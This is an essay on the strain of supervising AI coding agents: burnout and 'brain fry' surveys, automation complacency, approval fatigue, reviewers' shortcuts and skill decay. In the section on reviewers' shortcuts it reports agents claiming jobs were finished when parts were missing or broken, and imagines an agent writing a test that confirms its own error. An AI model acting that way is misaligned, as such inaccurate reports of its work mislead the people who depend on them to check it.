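Burnout develops over months and involves more than tiredness, so someone can finish a day of supervising agents too tired to think without being burned out. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome caused by chronic work stress that has not been successfully managed. It has three parts: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The WHO does not classify it as a medical condition.

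This definition closely follows the work of the psychologist Christina Maslach, whose standard questionnaire asks how often people have had such symptoms over the past year. In *Latent burnout profiles* (2016), Michael Leiter and Maslach sorted the answers from two large datasets into five patterns. People with the burnout pattern scored high on all three parts. Those who scored high only on exhaustion formed a separate group, called "Overextended". Most of the complaints about supervising agents describe something like overextension, often on just one bad day.

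Overextension may still be a warning sign of burnout. Maslach and Leiter (2016) explain in *Understanding the burnout experience* that early theories expected exhaustion first, then cynicism, then a sense of failure. They also argue that overload does the most harm when it is constant and leaves people little chance to recover. If supervising agents drains people every day, burnout is a reasonable concern.

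Some researchers doubt that burnout is a real syndrome. Bianchi and Schonfeld (2023), in *Examining the evidence base for burnout*, point out that exhaustion tends to go with symptoms of depression more than with cynicism or a sense of failure. They also cite a large meta-analysis in which stress at work only weakly predicted burnout. If they are right, researchers can't assume that an agent user's exhaustion comes from using agents, or even from work.

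### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known figures come from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), an article for *Harvard Business Review*, reports on a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, which Search Engine Journal dates to January 2026. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, the researchers had seen people complain online about burnout from AI and wanted to find out how it was affecting workers.

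Researchers asked people whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools too much, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slow decisions and headaches. One finance director went back and forth with an AI until they could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

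Respondents reported whether this had ever happened to them, so one bad afternoon was enough for a yes. The 14% therefore doesn't measure how many people had brain fry in January, or how many had it often. The question also specified AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether AI or something else, such as a deadline, had tired them out. The rate was 18% in software development, 26% in marketing and 6% in legal departments.

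The survey's other results come from three different comparisons, which press reports often run together:

| People compared | What they reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| High and low oversight of AI | Mental effort | 14% more |
| | Mental fatigue | 12% more |
| | Information overload | 19% more |
| With and without brain fry | Decision fatigue | 33% more |
| | Minor errors | 11% more |
| | Major errors | 39% more |
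| | Intention to quit | 34% compared with 25% |
| Using and not using AI to replace repetitive tasks | Burnout score | 15% lower |

Sources describe "oversight" differently. ITPro describes it as directly overseeing AI agents. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and contrasts it with an agent completing administrative tasks. By that description, someone who spends the day checking a chatbot's drafts could have more oversight work than someone with three background agents.

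Some of these differences are also smaller or less certain than they sound. If people rated their fatigue on a five-point scale, 12% more could mean an average of about 3.4 instead of 3.0. Even if all 1,488 respondents used AI, only about 208 had experienced brain fry. With a group that size, the true gap in intention to quit could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percentage points because of sampling error alone.

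Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show that brain fry caused the errors or the wish to leave. A developer with an impossible deadline and a bad manager might feel fried, make mistakes and look for another job, with or without AI. People who already want to leave may also remember their fatigue and errors more readily, and nobody checked the reported errors against actual work.

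BCG also asked how productive people felt with different numbers of AI tools. ITPro reports that felt productivity rose sharply with a second tool, rose less with a third, and fell with a fourth. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* also puts the peak at three tools. This doesn't mean people should run at most three sessions in parallel, because one developer may run five sessions in a single tool, while another may use a chatbot, a transcription service and an image generator at different times of day.

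Surprisingly, brain fry and burnout seem largely unrelated. In UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), the study's co-author Gabriella Kellerman distinguishes emotional and physical exhaustion from being mentally overwhelmed. The article reports that people with brain fry did not have burnout, which presumably means they had no more burnout than other people, since some of a group that size would be burned out anyway. Kellerman warns that employers who look only for burnout will miss the strain that AI causes.

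But the separation depends partly on the questionnaire. According to *The physical activity paradox*, a study of burnout and exercise, Wilmar Schaufeli and colleagues have argued that the definition of burnout should include difficulty concentrating. Maslach and Leiter describe one existing questionnaire that includes "cognitive weariness". People with brain fry would probably score higher on a questionnaire like that, even if their condition were no different.

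The Decoder points out that BCG advises companies on adopting AI. A consultancy has something to gain from finding that AI strains workers unless their employers reorganize the work. This is a reason to treat the survey's management advice as less well supported than its description of the fatigue, but not to dismiss the survey, which also contains good news about AI.

### Eight months at one company

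Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how the work itself changes by following a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. ITPro reports that the company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Ye regularly watched people work on site, went to meetings and did more than 40 interviews. Ye described the results to Laura Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school.

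People took on a wider range of tasks, including work that had belonged to someone else or that they wouldn't have attempted before. This can be satisfying, but people have little experience judging kinds of work that are new to them.

Work also spread into breaks. Because starting a task took only a sentence or two, people sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. But each prompt produces something to read. If Ruth starts an agent on her way to lunch, she has its work to review when she gets back, and may well think about it while she eats.

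Finally, people kept more work going at once. They ran AI in the background while they reviewed code, wrote documents or sat in meetings, and some ran several agents. They also revived jobs they had long put off, because an agent could now do them. Many of these had presumably waited because they weren't very important, but they still needed someone's attention once an agent started on them.

Ye was most surprised by the difference between how people felt in the moment and how they felt overall. While they were prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and new abilities. When they looked back over their work, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes one worker who told the researchers that people who had expected to work less did not: "You just work the same amount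 or even more."

Reports of the study often claim more than the researchers do. Rogelberg writes that the extra work led to more burnout. Ye was more cautious, telling Counts that the pace may be hard to sustain and that constant switching with little recovery can impair judgment over time. Observation and interviews are good for discovering how work expands, but they don't measure burnout. The research was also still in progress, and it had no similar company without AI for comparison, so nobody can say how much busier these people would have become anyway.

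Ranganathan and Ye recommend that organizations develop an "AI practice", habits that govern when people use AI and when they stop. Before a major decision, a team might pause to hear one argument against it. People could collect updates that aren't urgent and deal with them together, and keep some hours free of interruptions. Ranganathan and Ye also want time set aside for colleagues to talk, because people who work mostly with AI can end up working alone. The researchers haven't tested these habits, but the experiments on batched notifications and well-timed interruptions give some support to the advice about updates.

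### What heavy users describe

Programmers had been describing similar experiences on blogs and social media. After reading Ranganathan and Ye's article, Willison (2026) wrote that he had noticed the same effect in himself and that "the productivity boost these things can provide is exhausting". Osmani made a similar complaint about background vigilance. A senior engineering manager told BCG's researchers, "I was working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem."

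Others describe a compulsion to keep the agents busy. Francesco Bonacci, founder of the software company Cua AI, called the result "vibe coding paralysis". In his account, AI finishes work so quickly that people have time to think of new projects, which they hand to more agents. They end up with a lot of half-finished work and can't make sense of any of it. He wrote that "the more capability you have, the more you feel compelled to use it". Steve Yegge, a longtime programming blogger, compared AI to a vampire that feeds on people's energy.

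Agents may also take away the easy tasks that used to give people a rest. *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports psychologists' warning that people need such tasks to recover. A developer who used to spend half an hour renaming variables between two difficult decisions may now go straight from one decision to the next.

BCG found that people who handed repetitive tasks to AI had lower burnout scores, which seems to conflict with this. Both could be true, because a dull task can give someone a rest and still demoralize them if they have to do it for a year. Someone who no longer has to do it might become less cynical about the job and still be more tired by the end of the day. ITPro reports that handing off routine work went with less burnout but not necessarily less mental fatigue in the survey, which fits this explanation. Axios, however, reports that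 handing off this work can reduce brain fry too. People who handed off dull tasks may also have had less burnout because they already had better jobs, with more say over what they did.

Personal accounts like these show that the problem exists, often before any other evidence does, and suggest what researchers should measure. They can't show how common it is, because people who calmly run one agent have little reason to write about it. They also can't separate the effect of agents from everything else in a person's life, since a startup founder might well be exhausted without any agents.

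People who write about running many agents are also unusual. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee at OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, had Codex working for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, or the equivalent of three agents running around the clock.

Less extreme users often enjoy the work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined observations of 13 experienced developers with a survey of 99. The developers generally enjoyed using agents as long as they stayed in control, which they did by planning the work and checking all the output. Maslach and Leiter report a clear link between burnout and a lack of control, so an agent user who decides how many sessions to run may be at less risk than someone whose manager decides. However, the study predates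 the agents of 2026, which made it easier to hand over large jobs.

### Studies of developers' stress

*From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2025) surveyed 442 developers, recruited mainly through open-source projects, to try to explain burnout among those who use generative AI. It applied a common theory that people burn out when a job's demands persistently exceed the resources they have to meet them. The demands it studied were workload and organizational pressure, and the resources were autonomy and support for learning to use AI. Adopting AI was associated with more burnout where it increased pressure and workload, while autonomy and time to learn were associated with less burnout.

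The results are plausible, but the questionnaire may overstate the link between workload and burnout. One statement about workload was "I often have to do more work than I can do well", and one of the four statements about burnout was about whether the workload was manageable. People who agree with the first will tend to say their workload is unmanageable, whether or not they are burned out. The burnout score also counted job insecurity, which is different from exhaustion and is a reasonable response to news of layoffs. A single survey also can't show whether AI added to people's burnout or burned-out people found AI more of a burden.

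One of the 442 described something closer to burnout than most of the bloggers did. This developer could "move mountains of work" with AI but added, "I am losing my passion for the work". Maslach includes loss of interest in her definition of cynicism, and a good night's sleep may not restore that interest.

*Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of stress that software professionals attribute to technology, found mixed experiences. One participant said that reviewing plausible but faulty AI code had taken longer than writing the feature themselves would have. Another had been given data science work after layoffs attributed to AI, though stress from extra work after a layoff has little to do with supervising agents. A third complained that AI had ended conversation during brainstorming. Some participants reported no such stress, and others said AI made their work easier.

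InternetUA's *Замість полегшення — вигорання* ("Burnout instead of relief", 2026) reports on a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. The workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI context, checking its answers and fixing its mistakes. Those who spent a disproportionate amount of time on this were 73% more likely to be looking for a new job. But looking for a job is a poor measure of burnout, because people also change jobs for better pay, and those who know AI well may have more offers.

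None of these studies measured the same people's burnout before and after they started to supervise agents. The fairly steady ratings of mental effort in Vella and Blincoe's two surveys are mildly reassuring, but they don't rule out growing exhaustion. Supervising AI seems to leave some people mentally exhausted, at least occasionally. Whether it causes burnout in Maslach's sense is unknown, and it could even reduce burnout among people who use AI mainly to get rid of tedious work.

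### What employers reward

Managers influence how much agent work people take on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of companies that push their staff to use AI. Shopify called effective use a fundamental expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

The researchers then followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (packages of code changes that the company has accepted). The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the target was announced, but each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

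People worked somewhat more. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Extra working days accounted for up to a fifth of the increase in output, so most of the gain came from getting more done per day. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. More changes also went through automated review.

This study is the best record so far of how AI changes the amount of work over time, but it doesn't measure how anyone felt. Reviewers who approve a change without comment may be overwhelmed, or they may be sensibly leaving routine checks to software. The study does show that the extra work can fall on people who didn't choose it. When a developer starts another agent, the colleague who has to review the result has less say in that decision.

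Some employers reward AI use itself. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that some give credit for the volume of AI output or for the number of tokens a person consumes, tokens being the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. Axios also reports that some employers consider AI use in performance reviews, which could encourage people to overdo it.

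A token target can be met with work that nobody reads, whereas a target for merged pull requests at least requires somebody to accept the work. At ten o'clock, Ruth has two agents running and a proposal to finish. If her bonus depended on tokens, she would do best to start two more agents on any job, even though the proposal might be worth more to the company and she would have two more results to review. Writing careful briefs would reduce her bonus if it helped agents finish in fewer attempts, because they would use fewer tokens.

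No study has compared workers who have token targets with similar workers who don't, so the harm from these targets is still an inference. BCG's results offer some indirect support. People whose employers valued work-life balance reported 28% less fatigue, according to The Decoder, and Rogelberg reports that brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. But the same people rated both their employer and their fatigue, and tired workers may judge their managers more harshly.

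BCG's researchers advise companies to limit the number of agents each person oversees, to stop judging productivity by how intensively people use AI, and to resist adding work because AI has made some tasks faster. A company can easily drop a target for token use, but keeping the workload from growing is harder, because the employees Ranganathan and Ye studied often took on extra work without being asked. They saw their colleagues doing more and felt some pressure to keep up. Workloads could therefore grow even at a company with no targets, unless managers also decide which of the newly possible tasks are not worth doing.

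## Why do people who watch automation miss its mistakes?

People miss a machine's mistakes when they are overloaded, but also when they have time to look and know that it sometimes fails. Their attention fades during a long watch. When they have other work to do, they stop checking a machine that always behaves the same way. People who have only been watching are also slow to understand a problem when they have to take over.

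### Watching is hard work

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing signals late in their watches, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer that moved one small step per second around a blank clock face. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

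Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that people detect less as a watch goes on because of something closer to exhaustion than boredom. People who have just finished a watch rate its workload as high on the NASA Task Load Index and report more stress than before it. Blood flow to the brain also slows during the watch as detection gets worse. It doesn't slow in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect, so the effort of watching seems to cause the slowing.

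Few agent users work like Mackworth's observers. The closest are the people in Pu and colleagues' interviews who sat reading an agent's reasoning trace, but most runs end within minutes, which leaves little time for attention to fade. The decline in attention seems more likely to matter when someone spends a long afternoon answering approval requests.

### Having something else to do

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions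 that the software missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some people the software always caught 14 of them, for others it always caught 9, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted. The researchers told everyone that the software wasn't completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

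In the 1993 experiment, people whose software alternated caught about 82% of its misses, while people whose software was consistent caught about 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, whichever software they had. They could see the malfunctions, so those with other tasks had probably stopped looking.

Frequent mistakes didn't keep people alert either. In the early version, people whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block were no better at catching them than people whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early view of how a machine behaves and stop questioning it if the machine's behavior doesn't change. But each level had only about six people, and no airline would accept software that missed one malfunction in eight. In later experiments, the automation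 failed only once in three sessions, and this high reliability severely impaired monitoring.

Ruth was in a similar position at 9:27, when B asked to delete and reinstall some packages. She was busy writing her proposal and B had caused no problems, so she glanced at the request and approved it. Passing tests are the software equivalent of the green light, which may be why the developers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed defects that set off no warning.

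### Taking over after only watching

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have only been monitoring a process are slow and make mistakes when they must take it over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by having people make navigation decisions for a car trip. A computer program gave some of them suggestions and made the decisions for others. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

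People who had left everything to the program took longer to decide. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was being given the solution instead of working on the problem themselves.

Leaving people part of the task may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight experiment in which the computer either did all of a weapons task or found and identified the target and left the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves.

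People who monitor automation can sometimes be more aware of what is happening than if they did the task themselves. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers could be more aware of the situation around them when the car drove than when they drove by hand, if they had a reason to look out for hazards. Presumably they had more attention to spare. Drivers who did something else while the car drove became less aware.

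Short absences from a task may also do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one to the computer for ten, and then took it back. Their performance was not measurably worse afterward. But a gauge works the same way after ten minutes, whereas an agent may have produced code that its user has never seen. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to make a tiny change, such as a font size, to code an agent had written, but first spent quite a while working out how the code worked.

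### Better most of the time, worse when it fails

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to find out what happens as machines take over more of a task. They ranked automation by how much it did and at which stage. A machine that only gathers information ranks low, one that analyzes it ranks higher, and one that chooses an action and carries it out ranks near the top. Background agents would also rank near the top.

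With more automation, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though less consistently. But people performed worse when the automation failed, and they were less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely once the automation selected actions as well as analyzing information.

Whether automation is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does, as well as on the direction of these effects. Suppose an agent saves Ruth 30 minutes on each job that goes well, and a job that goes wrong adds three hours of work. She saves time overall if fewer than one job in seven goes wrong. If each failure instead adds three eight-hour days of work, because she doesn't notice it until customers complain, she saves time only if fewer than one job in 49 goes wrong.

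Other researchers have disputed the trade-off. David Kaber objected that individual experiments don't show consistent trends as automation increases, which makes the ranking a poor guide for designers. Wickens, who helped write the meta-analysis and defends the trade-off, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that changes to the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning question how much the 18 experiments reveal about complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable and different in kind from simple systems. In 2020 they reported no such trade-off among operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. None of the 18 experiments involved anything like today's agents, so they give a reason to expect trouble when an agent fails but can't be used to predict how much.

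### Two faults in two hundred

Suppose Ruth's agents give her 200 small changes to review in a month, and two contain a serious fault. The table shows her chances of finding them if she catches 80% of faults, about the same as people with alternating software, or 33%, like people with consistent software.

| Outcome for the month | Catches 80% of faults | Catches 33% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Finds both faults | 64% | 11% |
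| Finds one | 32% | 44% |
| Finds neither | 4% | 45% |

At the lower rate, Ruth has almost a 50% chance of reading all 200 changes and finding nothing. If that happens, her month will look exactly like one in which the agents made no serious mistakes, and she might reasonably decide to check less. A fault she missed may not show up for weeks, so she gets no warning that her checking has gotten worse.

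Careful checking also takes more time per fault caught when faults are rare. If Ruth catches 80% of faults by spending four minutes on each change and 33% by spending one minute, the careful method takes ten more hours over the month and catches about one more fault on average. The extra time is worth spending if that fault would charge customers twice, but not if it would put a button in the wrong place.

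People can miss a larger share of faults just because faults are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, the same rate as the faults in Ruth's pile. When people almost never find anything, they give up each search sooner.

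### Approving without looking

Developers who use agents have to check both the code and the agent's actions, such as running commands, because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

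The survey covered seven types of action, so a developer counts toward the 61% even if they rush through only one of them. The share of all respondents who often rushed through a given type ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. These figures are less alarming than the 61%, though 21% is still high for files that sensitive.

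Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also approved without close review more often than other developers did.

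These are reported habits. Wu and colleagues note that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. Someone who approves the same harmless command for the fiftieth time isn't being careless, but the survey can't distinguish that person from one who would approve anything.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, though nothing dangerous ran when the others approved. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

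That drop resembles the vigilance decrement, although the people who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were probably less careful than they would have been with their own projects, because they had nothing at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to publish an unflattering result about human approval, because it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

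Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. They may find it easier to judge a plan than a single command, or the plans may be wrong more often.

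Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this kind of inattention as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing agents for long periods wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognize fatigue. Their position paper relies heavily on older research about automation, so it offers more argument than new evidence.

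### Checking less, or checking differently?

Experienced users let agents do more without asking, but they also interrupt them more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users did so in about 9%.

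Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The change could be an improvement, because a request to run a command shows little about whether the agent has understood the job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, misunderstanding was the most common reason for intervening. Someone who follows the work as a whole may notice that it has gone in the wrong direction, even if every command looks harmless.

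The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they seem. The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder jobs, and that new users approve each action partly because that was the default setting. People who stay for 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten.

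People often interrupted Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, but 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had enough help to continue alone.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks exactly as often as they should will still miss some. To show complacency, a researcher has to know how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does, use that to work out how often people should check, and compare it with how often they do. Neither Anthropic's usage data nor the survey includes that comparison. The usage data do show that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention.

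Switching to monitoring seems sensible for work that people can undo. It is riskier for actions such as emailing a customer or deleting the only copy of a file, because a person who notices afterwards can't reverse them. Such actions appear to be rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. If agents asked for approval only before those, people would see about one request for every 125 actions and might read each one. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest letting low-risk actions go ahead and requiring approval for risky ones.

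### Reviewers' shortcuts

Developers also save effort when they review finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in their interviews:

- Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, since test results are quicker to read than code.
- Some skimmed the code, the summary or the agent's stated reasons for anything odd.
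- Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

All four save time but fail in different circumstances. A plan is useful evidence only if the agent kept to it, and 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often saw agents report that a job was finished when parts were missing or broken. Tests can also mislead if the agent wrote them. If A decides that partial refunds don't count, it may write a test that confirms its own mistake. One interviewee thought people could ignore the code entirely if the tests were good enough and people took full responsibility for them.

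Trusting an agent on an unfamiliar subject seems the most dangerous shortcut, because people then do the least checking on the subjects they know least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. Matching answers are good evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same ones.

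Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. Some of their interviewees adjusted their checking to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents run freely on prototypes. Checking is complacent only if it falls short of the risk, so light checking may be right for a prototype. But the interviews date from mid-2025, and if agents now make fewer mistakes, developers will have fewer chances to discover that a shortcut has failed.

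### Giving the task back for a while

One remedy is to have people do the automated task themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with a similar flight simulation, in which people steered and managed fuel while software monitored the engine. In one group, everybody took over the engine task for the middle ten minutes of the second of three half-hour sessions. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The control groups left the task to the software throughout.

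During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the software's failures. Two groups then did ten minutes of manual work, and both caught significantly more failures afterward. The experiment continued for another 40 minutes after the manual work, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

It also isn't clear why the remedy works. Ten minutes of watching the gauges may remind people what a malfunction looks like, show them how often one happens, or just get them used to looking again. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces both the complacency and the recovery in a computer model made of simple connected units that learn. Wolfe's team similarly found that in baggage searches, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards.

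Ruth could adapt the idea by doing a payment job by hand, or by writing a few calendar tests herself before she reads C's. This would take much longer than ten minutes at the gauges, so she could do it only now and then, preferably on work where a missed fault would do the most harm. It might help her notice an agent's mistakes, but that is a guess based on flight simulators, where every malfunction looked much the same. Faults in code vary far more, so practice with one kind may not help her recognize another.

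## Did earlier automation cost pilots and other operators their skills?

A period of manual work improved people's monitoring in the simulator sessions, but those sessions lasted two hours at most, so they can't show what happens to people's skills when a machine does the work for years. Airlines and factories automated much of their work decades before anyone used AI agents, and researchers have since tested some of the people who stayed on to supervise the automation.

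### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mostly about continuous-process industrial plants, Bainbridge argues that engineers automate these plants because they think human operators are unreliable. But the operators still have to do whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators lose when they stop using them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are making the process swing. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something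 unusual has probably already happened.

Operators also need to understand the process well enough to find the fault. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They need to know the plant's current state too. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over within seconds doesn't have time for that.

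While the automation runs, operators are supposed to watch for failures, which people do badly. They are also supposed to check decisions that engineers gave to a computer because it makes them better than people do. Operators get some practice if the automation fails often, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge expected the problem to get worse over time. The first people to supervise automated plants still relied on skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, though those skills would decay. Later generations would never learn them at all (never-skilling). At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators switched the process back to manual at night unless managers were there, seemingly because they saw the danger or just disliked the new job.

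Bainbridge's argument predicts that automation will erode operators' skills, but not by how much. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and concluded that the ironies remained despite faster and more reliable technology. However, it relied on case studies, and measuring the loss requires testing operators' skills.

### How fast do people forget a skill?

Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the standard estimate of skill loss in 1998, in a meta-analysis of 53 articles on skills people had learned and then stopped using. Tatel (2023) reports their results in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. People lost almost no skill within a day. After more than a year without practice, they performed about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training (Tatel gives both figures). Someone who had been average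 would then rank below about nine in ten people who had just finished training.

Some kinds of performance suffered more than others:

| Task or measure | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mainly mental tasks | 1.15 |
| Mainly physical tasks | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 1.02 |
| Speed | 0.33 |
| Continuous tasks, such as tracking a target | 1.04 |
| Tasks with a fixed sequence of steps | 0.71 |

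The last two rows surprised Arthur and colleagues, because earlier reviews had found that people remember continuous tasks better. They suspected this was because most of the continuous tasks in their sample were also mental ones. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, supports their explanation. It found more decay in tasks with fixed steps and also in tasks with greater mental demands.

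The estimates for breaks of different lengths are less reliable. About half of the results came from breaks of a week or less, and only three from breaks of more than a year. The average loss was about 1.0 standard deviations after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months. People don't recover a skill by waiting, so the studies with short breaks must have used tasks that are easier to forget, such as memorizing nonsense syllables.

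Tatel repeated the analysis with research from the same period but included only skills that involve movement. The estimated loss of accuracy within the first week fell to 0.13 standard deviations. The much larger journal version of this work, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their accuracy gains from training after about 6.5 months, and half of their speed gains after about 13. The later research found a slower decline instead of the sharp early drop, but it confirms that skills weaken substantially after a year without practice.

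These figures may still understate skill loss in emergencies. A typical test allows several attempts, and people relearn quickly, so an average over all of them hides how bad the first one was. In an early study that Tatel describes, a psychologist practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained in 11 days. That is encouraging for someone returning to an old job, but an operator who has to take over a failing plant may get only one attempt.

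In another respect, the figures may be too high. Most of the people in these studies had recently learned a skill and then stopped using it altogether, whereas supervisors of automation often have years of experience and still see the work every day. Tatel found that even occasional practice slowed the loss of accuracy, and that people retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones. The monthly rates exclude purely mental work, so they can't predict how fast a programmer like Ruth would lose the ability to trace a fault through the payment code.

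### What pilots could still do without automation

Pilots are the best-studied supervisors of automation. An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and its flight management computer follows the route and works out what comes next. Pilots must still be able to do both jobs themselves.

In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept most of their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, but had gotten significantly worse at thinking tasks, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

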